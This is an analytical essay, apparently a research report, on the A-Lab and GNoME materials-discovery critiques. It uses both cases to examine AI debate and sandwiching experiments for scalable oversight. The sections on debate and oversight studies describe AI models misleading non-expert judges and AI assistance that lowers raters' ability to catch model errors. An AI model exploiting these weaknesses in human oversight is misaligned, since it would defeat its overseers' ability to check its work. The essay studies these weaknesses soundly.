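The two sides did not have equal access to the evidence. The A-Lab team had the powders, the instrument settings and the original measurements, while the critics worked from pictures of graphs in the paper's supplement. The critics' tracing software had trouble picking out the green dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the calculated pattern and the curve showing the difference between it and the data, then added the two to recover the measurements. They refined the result with GSAS-II, the program A-Lab had used. Without the instrument settings, they had to estimate the peak shapes from the data. Leeman and colleagues say the process was far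 from ideal and their fits are not definitive.

Tracing a graph is good enough to show that a large peak is missing, but it is a poor way to measure small differences in peak height, which for some compounds are the only sign of ordering. One such compound is MgTi₂NiO₆, a magnesium titanium nickel oxide. The critics fitted its pattern adequately with a known disordered compound and 2 per cent of nickel oxide, but they acknowledge that an exceptionally careful analysis of the peak heights, which the team was much better placed to do, might still show order.

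Neither side had the measurement needed to tell whether a magnesium vanadium copper oxide was ordered. Ordering should produce a new peak at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's data start at 10 degrees. A slightly wider scan of the same powder might have answered the question, but only the A-Lab team had the powder.

On the other hand, the evidence was easy for a judge to trust, because the critics made no measurements of their own and argued from curves that their opponents had published. A reader who suspected the critics of bias could compare their traced curves with the originals.

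### Condition 2: each side must answer the other

Neither side had to answer the other. Ceder chose which points to address, and his laboratory did not respond to Chemistry World's questions about the preprint in time for its article. *Nature*'s correction came 22 months after the *PRX Energy* paper.

Under the rules of debate, the critics could have asked the team whether the tin and antimony atoms in the tin compound are ordered. If the team said yes, it would have to produce evidence that a powder pattern cannot supply, and if it said no, it would be describing a compound known since 1986. For Mg₃NiO₄, the critics hardly needed to ask, because the structure file already showed the metals as disordered. The team could avoid answering the question in public because Ceder replied in a LinkedIn post, where he could write about whatever he thought was important. He wrote about the performance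 of the autonomous system, on which he and Palgrave did not disagree much.

Irving and colleagues found that a liar does worse in debate when it must commit to an answer in advance, and the A-Lab team had similarly committed to its claims by publishing them in a journal. When the team later argued that the compounds were at least new to A-Lab, Leeman and colleagues could point out that the title and abstract described the materials as novel, which they called highly misleading.

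The critics also did not answer every claim in full. They published alternative fits for 11 of the 43 products and listed possible known matches for nearly all the others, but warned that they had not tested every match against the data. For four phosphates, they judged the original fits so poor that they went no further. They said that proving the syntheses was the A-Lab team's job. Debate allows a partial answer, since Bob needs to challenge only one of Alice's figures, but this works only if Alice then has to defend the figure he picks.

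### Condition 3: the dispute narrows to a checkable step

Some of the critique's objections are much easier for a non-chemist to check than others. Checking some of the changed structure files takes almost no chemistry. Crystallographers give each type of symmetry a standard number, and a program called FINDSYM can work out that number from a structure file. For four of the eight compounds with changed files, the program's number differs from the one in the paper. Mg₃NiO₄, for example, should be 221 but comes out as 225. A careful reporter could confirm that the numbers differ without knowing what they mean.

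The poor fits are nearly as easy to see, because even a beginner can spot a strong peak in the data that is missing from the calculated curve. Working out what caused the peak takes knowledge. For a barium zirconium tin oxide, the critics matched the leftover peaks to two known barium compounds, which made up 44 and 21 per cent of the sample, and two unreacted starting materials. A lay reader can see that this fit leaves fewer peaks unexplained, but not whether another combination would fit equally well.

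Leeman and colleagues warn against relying on statistics that measure how well a calculated pattern matches the data. Comparing two of these numbers would be the easiest check for a non-expert judge, because software produces them automatically, but it would often mislead. A completely unexplained peak and a slight error in the shape of the peaks can worsen the statistic by the same amount, but the first may mean that the whole model is wrong and the second is usually harmless. The absence of a small peak might barely change the statistic and still rule out the ordered crystal.

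Arguments about ordering depend on predicting the ordered crystal's pattern. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the 21.1 degrees predicted for Mg₃NiO₄. The 59 and 33 per cent predicted for Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ require specialised software, so most readers would have to take them on trust, though the two sides would probably have agreed on them if asked. When opponents in a debate agree on a point, the judge doesn't have to settle it. The A-Lab team and the critics never went through the compounds together to record what they agreed on.

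Sometimes a third party can provide the check. Yamamoto and colleagues, whose work the critics cite, made one of A-Lab's targets, a barium sodium tantalum vanadium oxide, and determined its structure. They found that the structure repeats every six layers, whereas the predicted one repeats every twelve. This is better evidence than any argument about A-Lab's diffraction pattern, but debate as Irving and colleagues describe it has no step for doing an experiment.

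### Condition 4: a false claim is harder to defend than to refute

Leeman and colleagues accuse the A-Lab team of errors rather than dishonesty, so the condition here concerns mistaken claims. It clearly holds for a single compound such as Mg₃NiO₄, because one missing peak is enough to refute the claim, however skillfully it is defended.

The paper's main claim was harder to attack because it was a count. In a debate, Bob wins by exposing one flaw. If Palgrave had refuted the claim for only one compound, the count would have dropped from 41 to 40, and few readers would have cared. The critics therefore had to go through all 43 products. The robots had made most of them in 17 days, and a team of seven took about two months to post a reply. The job was manageable because one mistake, neglecting disorder, explained so many of the failures.

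A judge with less time could have picked one of the 36 claimed successes at random and asked the two sides to argue about it alone. By the critics' count, half of the 36 had a very poor fit, and the only problem with another 13 was the lack of evidence for ordering. For at least six of those 13, the critics themselves say that ordering would barely alter the pattern. So in about one draw in six, neither side could refute the other, and the judge would have to fall back on the burden of proof.

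Palgrave found specific flaws in the A-Lab paper within days, so it was not an obfuscated argument. He could find them because the team had published a plot and a structure file for every product. If the team had published only a list of 41 formulas and a success rate, an expert might have suspected that something was wrong, as Bob did when he had seen only the bank statement, but could not have identified the flaws.

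### Condition 5: the judge decides on the arguments

No judge saw the whole exchange. Readers of X saw Palgrave's examples, readers of LinkedIn saw Ceder's answer, and *Nature*'s editors had a private letter. The full argument about disorder appeared in a 29-page paper for specialists, and probably few of the people who saw the earlier posts read it.

General readers mostly received conclusions. The technology news site 404 Media quoted the critics' statement that their analysis of all 43 products had found no new materials, and named Schoop, Palgrave and their universities. Readers of that passage learn that qualified people disagree with the paper but get no argument to assess. They are like a debate judge who sees only one debater's closing statement and credentials.

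Chemistry World gave more of the reasoning and also asked an outside solid-state chemist, Susan Latturner of Florida State University. She thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal but agreed with Palgrave about the products. Many of the patterns from different products were identical, she said, because A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound. That is a good, simple argument, which anyone can check by comparing two graphs. But she also blamed the AI for assuming that a different composition meant a new compound, when the researchers had chosen that test of novelty by picking targets missing from the ICSD.

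VentureBeat wrote that AI was a promising tool for materials science but was not ready to work alone. Palgrave and Ceder could both accept that conclusion, because Palgrave had said that some human verification was still necessary and Ceder had conceded that a person could analyse the samples better. But it left open whether A-Lab had made any new materials, which a debate judge would have had to decide because the rules require a winner.

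## How critics judged GNoME's 384,870 predictions from a sample

Seven chemists needed about two months to review A-Lab's 43 products. At that pace, they would need about 1,500 years to review the 384,870 crystals in GNoME's public database. Refuting a single entry would also do little to weaken Merchant and colleagues' claim, which would hold even if a few thousand entries were wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), a peer-reviewed article in *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri asked whether GNoME's predictions were credible, novel and useful. Both are chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Seshadri is an executive editor of the journal. They drew a random sample of entries to judge the rest, used a computer to count a feature of every entry, and found an error basic enough to raise doubts about whether anyone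 had checked the list. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

### The first 250 entries

The critics began with GNoME Explorer, a set of 2,047 predictions that the Materials Project displays in detail, and read the first 250. They were looking for problems and did not claim that these entries were typical. This method can show what kinds of errors a list contains, but not how common they are.

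The problem Cheetham and Seshadri met most often was the one Leeman and colleagues had found in A-Lab's targets. GNoME had assigned separate positions to metals that would mix at random in a real crystal. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium each have their own positions, although their ions carry the same charge and differ in radius by only about 4 per cent. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the two would almost certainly mix, and the mixed crystal would have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a lanthanum compound known since 1960.

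Some of these similarities to known families of compounds were hard to spot because of how the database writes formulas. One entry, Ac(ErB₈)₃, has one actinium atom, three erbium atoms and 24 boron atoms. That is six borons for every metal atom, the same ratio as in lanthanum hexaboride, LaB₆. The predicted cell is also about as wide as the cubic cell of LaB₆ and four times as long. The arithmetic is simple, but a reader would have to know about hexaborides to think of doing it.

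Judging TbSmF₃₀ takes much less expertise. In a compound with metals, each fluorine atom takes up one electron. Terbium and samarium atoms usually give up three each, so one of each can supply six fluorine atoms, but the formula has 30. In the predicted crystal, many of the surplus atoms pair up into molecules of fluorine, F₂, which is a gas at room temperature. Some of these molecules sit on their own and others link the metal ions together. Cheetham and Seshadri knew of no fluoride with either feature. They suggested that the prediction might result from the difficulty of calculating the energy of an element that is normally a gas, since an error there could make a crystal with excess fluorine look stable.

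Palgrave gave 404 Media a simpler example, H₂O₁₁, and said that most high school students could see it was wrong. He concluded that nobody had done basic quality control. That seems fair, because a program that added up the electrons in each formula would have flagged TbSmF₃₀. But one absurd formula is weak evidence about the other 384,869. Cheetham and Seshadri mention more entries with a large excess of such elements but don't say how many, and they consider GNoME's overall compositions credible.

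### Ten entries out of 384,870

To assess the whole database, the two chemists picked ten entries and searched the ICSD for crystals with the same structure. They found a match for all ten.

Ten is a small sample, but it does rule some things out. Suppose a share p of the database has a known structure type. The chance that ten random draws will all have one is p¹⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

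p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

If the true share were below 74 per cent, all ten sampled predictions would match less than one time in 20. So a critic can be 95 per cent confident that the share is at least 74 per cent. Ten matches from a database of four million entries would support almost the same conclusion. But the other 26 per cent is about 100,000 crystals, twice as many as all the stable crystals on record before GNoME.

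The calculation assumes that every entry had the same chance of selection. Cheetham and Seshadri call their ten random but do not explain how they drew them. If they had picked formulas that caught their eye, the 74 per cent would not be valid. A sceptical reader could draw another ten, but would need to know a good deal of chemistry to match them.

A more serious limitation is that a new compound can have a known structure type. Magnesium oxide, for example, has the same structure as table salt but is a different compound. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say that chemists rarely find an entirely new structure type, because nature builds crystals from a small number of recurring units. Ten random entries from a list of compounds that nobody had ever made could easily produce ten matches too, so the result is almost no help in distinguishing a good list from a bad one. The Stack reported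 the point about known structures under the heading "Already known...", which a reader would naturally take to mean that chemists had already made the compounds.

One of the ten matches was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar elements in the periodic table, and niobium would probably mix with them in a compound like this. If all three are counted as one metal, there are 16 atoms of that metal, eight of iridium and four of nitrogen, which is four times the formula of the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N. The prediction is new only if the three metals occupy separate positions, which the two chemists thought unlikely.

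Another was Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈, which they matched to a known compound with lanthanum in place of actinium and rubidium in place of thallium. The match is not evidence that anyone had already made the actinium compound. It may be new, but hardly anyone could make it, because a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium.

In nine of the ten cases, the known structure belonged to a different symmetry group from the predicted one and was usually more symmetrical, as one would expect if GNoME had imposed an artificial order on atoms that really mix. The same kind of calculation for nine out of ten gives a lower bound of 61 per cent. This is lower than the 74 per cent bound but more relevant to the dispute, because it concerns whether the predicted crystals would form.

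The sample was also far too small to find rare successes. If one entry in 100 were a strikingly new compound, the database would contain about 3,800 of them, but ten random draws would miss them all about 90 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 were strikingly new, the critics would have needed to draw about 300 entries and find none. They wrote that they had not yet found a strikingly novel compound but expected the database to contain some, which is about as much as their evidence allowed.

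### Counting the whole database

Cheetham and Seshadri counted how often each of the 230 crystal symmetry types, called space groups, appears in GNoME's whole database, so the result doesn't depend on which cases they chose. In the ICSD, the two most common groups are Pnma and P2₁/c, with about 8 per cent of structures each. In GNoME's database, they make up 1.56 and 0.7 per cent respectively. Both are centrosymmetric, meaning that every atom has an identical partner directly opposite it through the crystal's centre. The four most common groups in GNoME's database all lack such a centre. Cheetham and Seshadri say these four make up about 34 per cent of the entries, although the counts in their table come to 35 per cent. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures.

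Anyone who can download the file can count the labels, but explaining the difference is harder. Cheetham and Seshadri blame artificial ordering, which lowers a crystal's symmetry. They also consider whether the cause could be temperature, since many real crystals become less symmetrical when they cool and DFT describes them at absolute zero. They had seen no sign of this in the entries they examined, but those were a small part of the database. The statistic is strong evidence that GNoME's list is unlike the list of crystals chemists have made, but it is not evidence that any particular entry is wrong.

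They also counted entries containing radioactive elements. The database has 18,138 entries with promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11 per cent of the list. They objected that almost nobody could use these compounds, even if GNoME's stability predictions are correct.

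### DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by every claim in the GNoME paper. It said that laboratories around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials and that the Materials Project had rated GNoME's database highly against other machine-learning models. It also said that some practices raised in the critique, such as using known structures with different elements, were deliberate.

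The last point is a good answer to the ten matches. One of GNoME's two methods starts from known crystals and swaps elements, so we should expect most of the results to have known structures. But the statement, as 404 Media reported it, did not mention the mixing of metals, TbSmF₃₀ or the radioactive elements.

The hundreds of materials were the 736 matches that Merchant and Cubuk had found in the scientific literature. Cheetham and Seshadri had not denied that some of GNoME's crystals exist. Researchers do not normally publish failed attempts to make a predicted crystal, so a literature search cannot give a success rate.

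In an October 2024 conference presentation, *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning*, DeepMind's Aykol still counted more than 400,000 new stable materials and 736 already made. The presentation also reported that researchers had used GNoME's predicted stabilities to help synthesise new chlorides of four elements. This is better evidence of usefulness than the 736 matches, because the predictions helped to guide the experiments. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME with the ICSD and listed 17 structures that laboratories had recently made. Neither result gives the proportion of GNoME's crystals that would form if somebody tried to make them.

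### Later tests

The most widely quoted estimate of that kind came from Johannes Margraf's group at the University of Bayreuth. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on compounds from the ICSD to predict from a formula alone whether different elements would share positions in the crystal. It was right for 90 per cent of the compounds held back from training, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing "ordered".

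They then ran the network on the February 2025 version of GNoME's list, which had grown to 554,054 entries. It assigned a probability of disorder above 0.5 to 84 per cent of the entries, and a probability of at least 0.7 to 80 per cent. For the Materials Project, the corresponding figures were 47 and 39 per cent.

At the stricter setting, the network wrongly flagged just under 5 per cent of the ordered compounds in its ICSD test as disordered. If its error rate were the same on GNoME's list, the true share of disordered compounds would be at least 79 per cent, close to the 80 per cent flagged. But the network was trained on compounds that chemists have made, and GNoME's are mostly unlike them. Jakob and colleagues attach significant uncertainty to the figure for this reason.

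They also tried the network on two sets of compounds from the public dispute. It classified as disordered nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten compounds, and 16 of the 23 A-Lab products that they counted as having a known disordered version. Critics had already called all of these compounds disordered, so the tests can reveal disorder that the network misses, but not how often it predicts disorder in ordered compounds.

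A disordered compound, in which elements mix at random, is as much a discovery as an ordered one if nobody has combined those elements before. The 80 per cent is therefore an estimate of the share of predicted structures that would fail to form, not the share of compounds that chemists already knew. Applied to the original 381,000, it would leave about 76,000 ordered crystals. Adding these to the 48,000 stable crystals on record before GNoME would multiply the total by about two and a half, instead of nearly nine.

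*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a computer search of 50,000 GNoME structures that found a disordered parent already on record for only 0.73 per cent. The researchers call this a lower bound because the search cannot find parents missing from the databases, and they say that manual inspection finds plausible disordered parents for many more. By contrast, Cheetham and Seshadri found a known relative for all ten structures in their sample, but they accepted relatives containing different elements. The number of GNoME crystals judged "already known" therefore depends heavily on what counts as a match.

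Automatic matching can also miss a compound that is in the database. Microsoft's MatterGen, a system that generates crystal structures, proposed a tantalum chromium oxide as new. Microsoft's team made it and found that the metals were disordered. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) showed that the oxide belonged to a solid-solution series known since the early 1970s, and that a nearly identical member was in the reference data the team had used to check for novelty. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), a review, describes recognising such cases as a central challenge for AI models that propose crystals.

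No published study appears to have tested a random sample of GNoME's list in a laboratory. The closest study is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Florida, which tested 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products by powder X-ray diffraction. Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal that a database had predicted, though in two cases it was not the most stable one predicted. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, including one that was in the ICSD although the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical". A-Lab had relied on that label to choose its targets.

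The Florida group also ran Jakob's network on every target. The network predicted a chance of disorder above one half for 14 of them, and none of these gave a crystal that the group could identify as the predicted one. Nine gave a disordered relative instead, but for three of those the group could not rule out the ordered version from X-rays. Two of the three contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table, so ordering would have added peaks at most 0.04 per cent as high as the tallest. Eight of the other 20 targets formed. These results support using the network as a warning, at least for alloys like these, but do not confirm the 80 per cent.

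Success rates for making predicted compounds vary greatly with the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention that Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. Neither of these rates nor the Florida one would be a safe guess for GNoME.

### Facts and words

Much of the argument between DeepMind and its critics was about whether to call the predictions materials. Both sides accepted that most of the structures were of known types and that nobody had made the great majority of the compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri called them "proposed compounds" because nobody had shown a use for them, while DeepMind called them materials because they were predicted to be stable. No experiment could settle which term was right, and replacing "new materials" with "predicted compounds"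 throughout the paper would have removed the objection.

"Stable" is harder to judge, because both sides could be right. Terbium and samarium might occupy separate positions at absolute zero, where the convex hull applies, and still mix in a furnace. The hull itself is also uncertain, since 14 of the 31 Florida targets listed in more than one database were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

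In the company's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk claimed more than that the 380,000 crystals were on the hull. They called them promising candidates for synthesis and wrote that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials. Evidence can count against these claims about laboratories and industry, and the radioactive entries do so directly. The space groups, the nine less symmetrical structures and Jakob's estimate all suggest that many of the crystals would not form as predicted. The dispute over TbSmF₃₀ is factual even at absolute zero, because if the energy of fluorine is wrong, the crystal was never on the true hull.

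The chemists also had trouble with the word "novel". Juelsholt suggests counting a new composition within a known solid solution as a new material if nobody had considered that part of the system before, or if the exact composition gives better properties. Both conditions can be checked, unlike a bare claim of novelty. The tantalum chromium oxide met neither condition. Chemists had mapped the series decades earlier, and Microsoft's team, which wanted a material that strongly resists compression, measured its resistance at 169 gigapascals, below the 181 reached by a known member of the series.

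## Sandwiching experiments, and how far the episode resembles one

Chemists such as Palgrave and Cheetham could find mistakes in the output of A-Lab and GNoME because they knew things about real crystals that the systems had missed. People who supervise future AI systems may not have that advantage. Sandwiching experiments measure how well people supervise AI without it, while experts can still check their work.

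### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the idea in a blog post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She used the example of medical advice. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness, and Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it tended to continue a user's text as a random person on the internet might. A patient who wanted the model's best advice had no obvious way to get it, or to tell whether they had got it.

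Cotra suggested choosing a task at which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another, and looking for a way to help the first group match the judgments of the second. People who cannot program might train a model to write code, for example, and people who know very little physics might train one to answer physics questions. Experts would first train a version of the model to show how good it can get.

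A commenter on the post argued that the experts and their data should be completely absent from the non-experts' attempt. Cotra agreed and said she should have stressed this more. The same commenter doubted that the problem would be easy to solve, because people have had it for centuries. For example, a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract usually gets a worse one if the owner doesn't know the law.

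Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

- The model has most of the knowledge that the task needs but does not use it reliably.
- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. They have to get good results from the model and have good grounds for trusting them.
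- The experts take no part until the end, when they score what the non-experts achieved. Until then the non-experts may not use any help from them, including anything they have already written.

If the non-experts fail, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method reliable enough for people to use where no expert can score their answers.

Debate is one method such an experiment can test. A non-expert judges the debate, and an expert later says whether the judge picked the right answer. Bowman and colleagues think debate suits the design particularly well. Even a helpful model has to argue for some wrong answers in a debate, so the non-experts face a model trying to mislead them.

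The argument over A-Lab could therefore resemble a debate without resembling a sandwiching experiment. To resemble both, it would have needed chemists who stayed out of the argument and later graded readers' conclusions.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also ran a first experiment of this kind. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections with the help of a chat model. MMLU is mostly practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

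Each collection had five participants. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84 and 89 per cent) and had beaten the model. Someone who outperforms the model is not a non-expert for this purpose. The results for the other eight were:

| Correct answers, per cent | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
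|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat the model alone by about ten percentage points on both tasks, though they remained well short of the experts.

The experiment was simpler than the one Cotra had in mind. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This helped them learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but it removed the hard part of real supervision, which is deciding whether to trust a method when nobody knows if its answers are right. Participants were also sometimes confidently wrong. The group answered correctly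 on 81 per cent of the exam questions for which its combined confidence reached the maximum of 99 per cent.

Some of the gain may have had little to do with supervision. A re-analysis of the data in *Confirmation bias* found that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Hard questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the researchers suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Someone who knows half the answers, and copies a model that is right 60 per cent of the time on the other half, scores 80 per cent without catching any of the model's mistakes. This strategy no longer improves on the model's own score once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

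### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The same researchers then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, three of which the model answered correctly. The participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after questioning the model. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75 per cent. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which did not improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong.

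In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, suggested by GPT-4, of points to check. The freelancers with the list scored 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. Another ten people, who used only web searches and never saw GPT-4's answers, also scored 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

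The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, and a bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. The researchers think people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. The peer-reviewed version of *Confirmation bias*, published in March 2026, cautions that the failure of these simple methods is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

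In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to writing the requirements for a website. The non-expert knows roughly what the site should do but cannot write a professional specification. The model breaks the job into small questions, and the non-expert picks or ranks options or says "don't know" or "don't care".

With GPT-5, the finished document met 67 per cent of the intended requirements, compared with 50 per cent after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gain was smaller, from 57 to 62 per cent. But in the main test, which had 37 cases, a language model played the user and another scored the documents. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases. The user in this experiment also already has the right answer in mind and needs help only in expressing it, whereas a newspaper reader doesn't know which crystals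 A-Lab made.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also had people work with a model on questions that had reference answers, though they did not call their study sandwiching. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items, many of them the kind of question that supervisors of AI face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Raters worked without help or with one of two kinds of help, and the majority answer of three raters counted as the human answer.

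Without help, the raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of the items the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 per cent.

For the first kind of help, Sonnet gave the raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. For the second kind, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The raters' accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the drops.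 If the help did cause them, it prevented many of the corrections that make a human check useful.

A sandwiching experiment also needs experts who outperform the model, and in some subjects experts no longer do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices using language models scored 25 per cent on a molecular biology test, experts about 33 per cent, and the best model on its own 49 per cent. A typical expert could not reliably mark that model's answers. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers will find it increasingly hard to collect expert answers to score people against.

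### Where A-Lab's analysis ranked

In the A-Lab episode, the closest thing to the model in the middle is the software that identified the products and fitted their diffraction patterns. At fitting patterns, it probably ranked between a non-expert and an expert. A referee with no training in crystallography could not have fitted a single pattern, and Ceder conceded that a trained crystallographer could have fitted them better than the software did.

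But a sandwiching experiment would have to test the paper's claim that each product was a new material. By the critics' count none of the 43 was, so someone who knew no chemistry could have got full marks by answering "no" every time. GNoME is just as hard to place between non-experts and experts. No chemist could estimate the energies of 2.2 million crystals by hand, but Palgrave thought most high school students could see that H₂O₁₁ was wrong.

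A-Lab's products alone would therefore make a poor test, because someone who doubted every claim would pass. In the *Confirmation bias* experiments, always trusting the model scored 75 per cent and always doubting it scored 25 per cent, so a perfect score required telling good answers from bad ones. A fair test would have to mix A-Lab's patterns with patterns from compounds that were new when chemists made them.

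Cotra's example also assumed that the model already contained the right advice and that a better way of asking would bring it out. Readers of *Nature* could not ask A-Lab's software anything. They could only look through the published files, some of which did contain the answer. The structure file for Mg₃NiO₄, for instance, already showed a disordered crystal.

### Non-experts with experts at hand

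A reporter who read the A-Lab paper on the day it came out was in much the same position as the freelancers in the second *Confirmation bias* experiment. Both had a confident written answer from a source that is usually right, and both could look things up online but could not do the analysis themselves. The freelancers at least knew that some of the answers were wrong. The paper's 71 per cent was the share of targets that the team believed it had made, and the reporter could not tell from it how often the identifications were mistaken.

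Some people may have been non-experts only because they were short of time. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time, as Bowman and colleagues did with the short stories. A crystallographer with one afternoon to check A-Lab's 43 refinements would be a non-expert in this sense, since the critics took about two months.

Almost no reader went long without expert opinion, because Palgrave was posting about the paper within days. Even on the first day, readers knew the paper had passed peer review, which looked like expert approval.

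Under the strict rules, non-experts could not have searched the ICSD either, because it is a record of what experts have found. They would have had only the paper, its supplement and whatever software they could get to help them. *Confirmation bias* relaxed this rule by letting people search the web.

### Who marked whom

In a sandwiching experiment, experts mark the non-experts' work, whereas Leeman and colleagues marked the A-Lab team's. *Nature*'s January 2026 correction also concerned the paper, not readers' judgments of it. Nobody appears to have asked readers or reporters, before or after the critique, which of the claims about the 43 compounds they believed, so there are no non-expert answers for experts to mark.

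If somebody had collected such answers, the critique would not have been reliable enough to serve as the answer key. Leeman and colleagues had traced their data from published graphs and did not regard their fits as definitive, whereas Shi and colleagues used only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90 per cent accurate. The powder pattern cannot provide any reference answer for A-Lab's lead tin antimony oxide, so an examiner would have to leave that compound out or make a different measurement.

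Experts may also disagree about what is wrong with a flawed answer. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts marked the errors in flawed solutions to difficult problems. Their agreement varied between problem sets, and in two sets the location of an error was ambiguous even when the experts had both the correct and the flawed answer. For A-Lab, the examiners would also have to be chemists who had taken no side, which rules out Palgrave and Schoop.

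### The same papers without Palgrave and Schoop

The biggest difference from a sandwiching experiment is that the experts joined in while the non-experts were still making up their minds. After Palgrave posted his first objections, people were reacting partly to him, which is closer to what researchers study when they test debate on human judges. Only the days between the paper's publication and his first post resemble sandwiching.

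Suppose *Nature* had published the same two papers but neither Palgrave nor Schoop had looked at them. A careful reader who knows no chemistry but has plenty of time goes through the plots of the 36 products that the A-Lab team classed as full successes. She can see when a strong peak in the data is missing from the calculated curve. If she catches every very poor fit, she rejects those 18 products and accepts the other 18.

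For 13 of the 18 compounds she accepts, the critics' only objection was the lack of evidence for ordering. Nothing in the plots would make her think of that. She might search the ICSD and find disordered relatives of some of these compounds, but she would have to know that a disordered relative counts against the claim. She would find no disordered relative of the magnesium copper phosphate. Like the freelancers, she might end up more confident than before.

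She would probably conclude that A-Lab had made about 18 new materials, half the number of full successes that the paper reported. That would be a real improvement for someone with no training. But the critics counted no new materials, and she would have no way of finding out that her number was still too high by their count.

Other chemists might have told her eventually. Cheetham and Seshadri found the same neglect of disorder in GNoME's list, and Juelsholt found it in Microsoft's work, so someone would probably have noticed it in A-Lab's results too. Removing two chemists would have delayed the correction more than prevented it. To recreate the situation that worries Cotra, in which a model outperforms every human expert, one would have to remove everybody who knows about disorder, and then nobody could mark her answers. A sandwiching experiment avoids this problem by having the experts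 wait until the non-experts have finished. Palgrave, by contrast, had every reason to speak up at once, because he thought a prominent paper was wrong.

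## Who judged the A-Lab dispute and what they decided

Debate assumes that the judges know less than the people arguing, but some of the people who judged A-Lab's products between 2023 and 2026 were experts. The judges were *Nature*'s referees and editors, reporters, readers in machine learning and in chemistry, and the reviewers who checked a new analysis of the data.

### Nature's referees and editors

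*Nature* received the manuscript on 16 May 2023 and accepted it on 10 October, 21 weeks later. The journal did not name the referees, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them knew crystallography. According to a note in the article by Szymanski and colleagues, the referees' reports are available. The article alone does not show whether any referee asked about disorder or earlier syntheses, but the reports might.

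The article covered robotics, language models, quantum-mechanical calculations, furnace chemistry and diffraction, and few people could have refereed all of it. A referee chosen for expertise in robotics would have been a non-expert on the materials the robots made. A crystallographer would have known what to look for, but probably had no time to refit 43 patterns, which later took seven critics just under six weeks.

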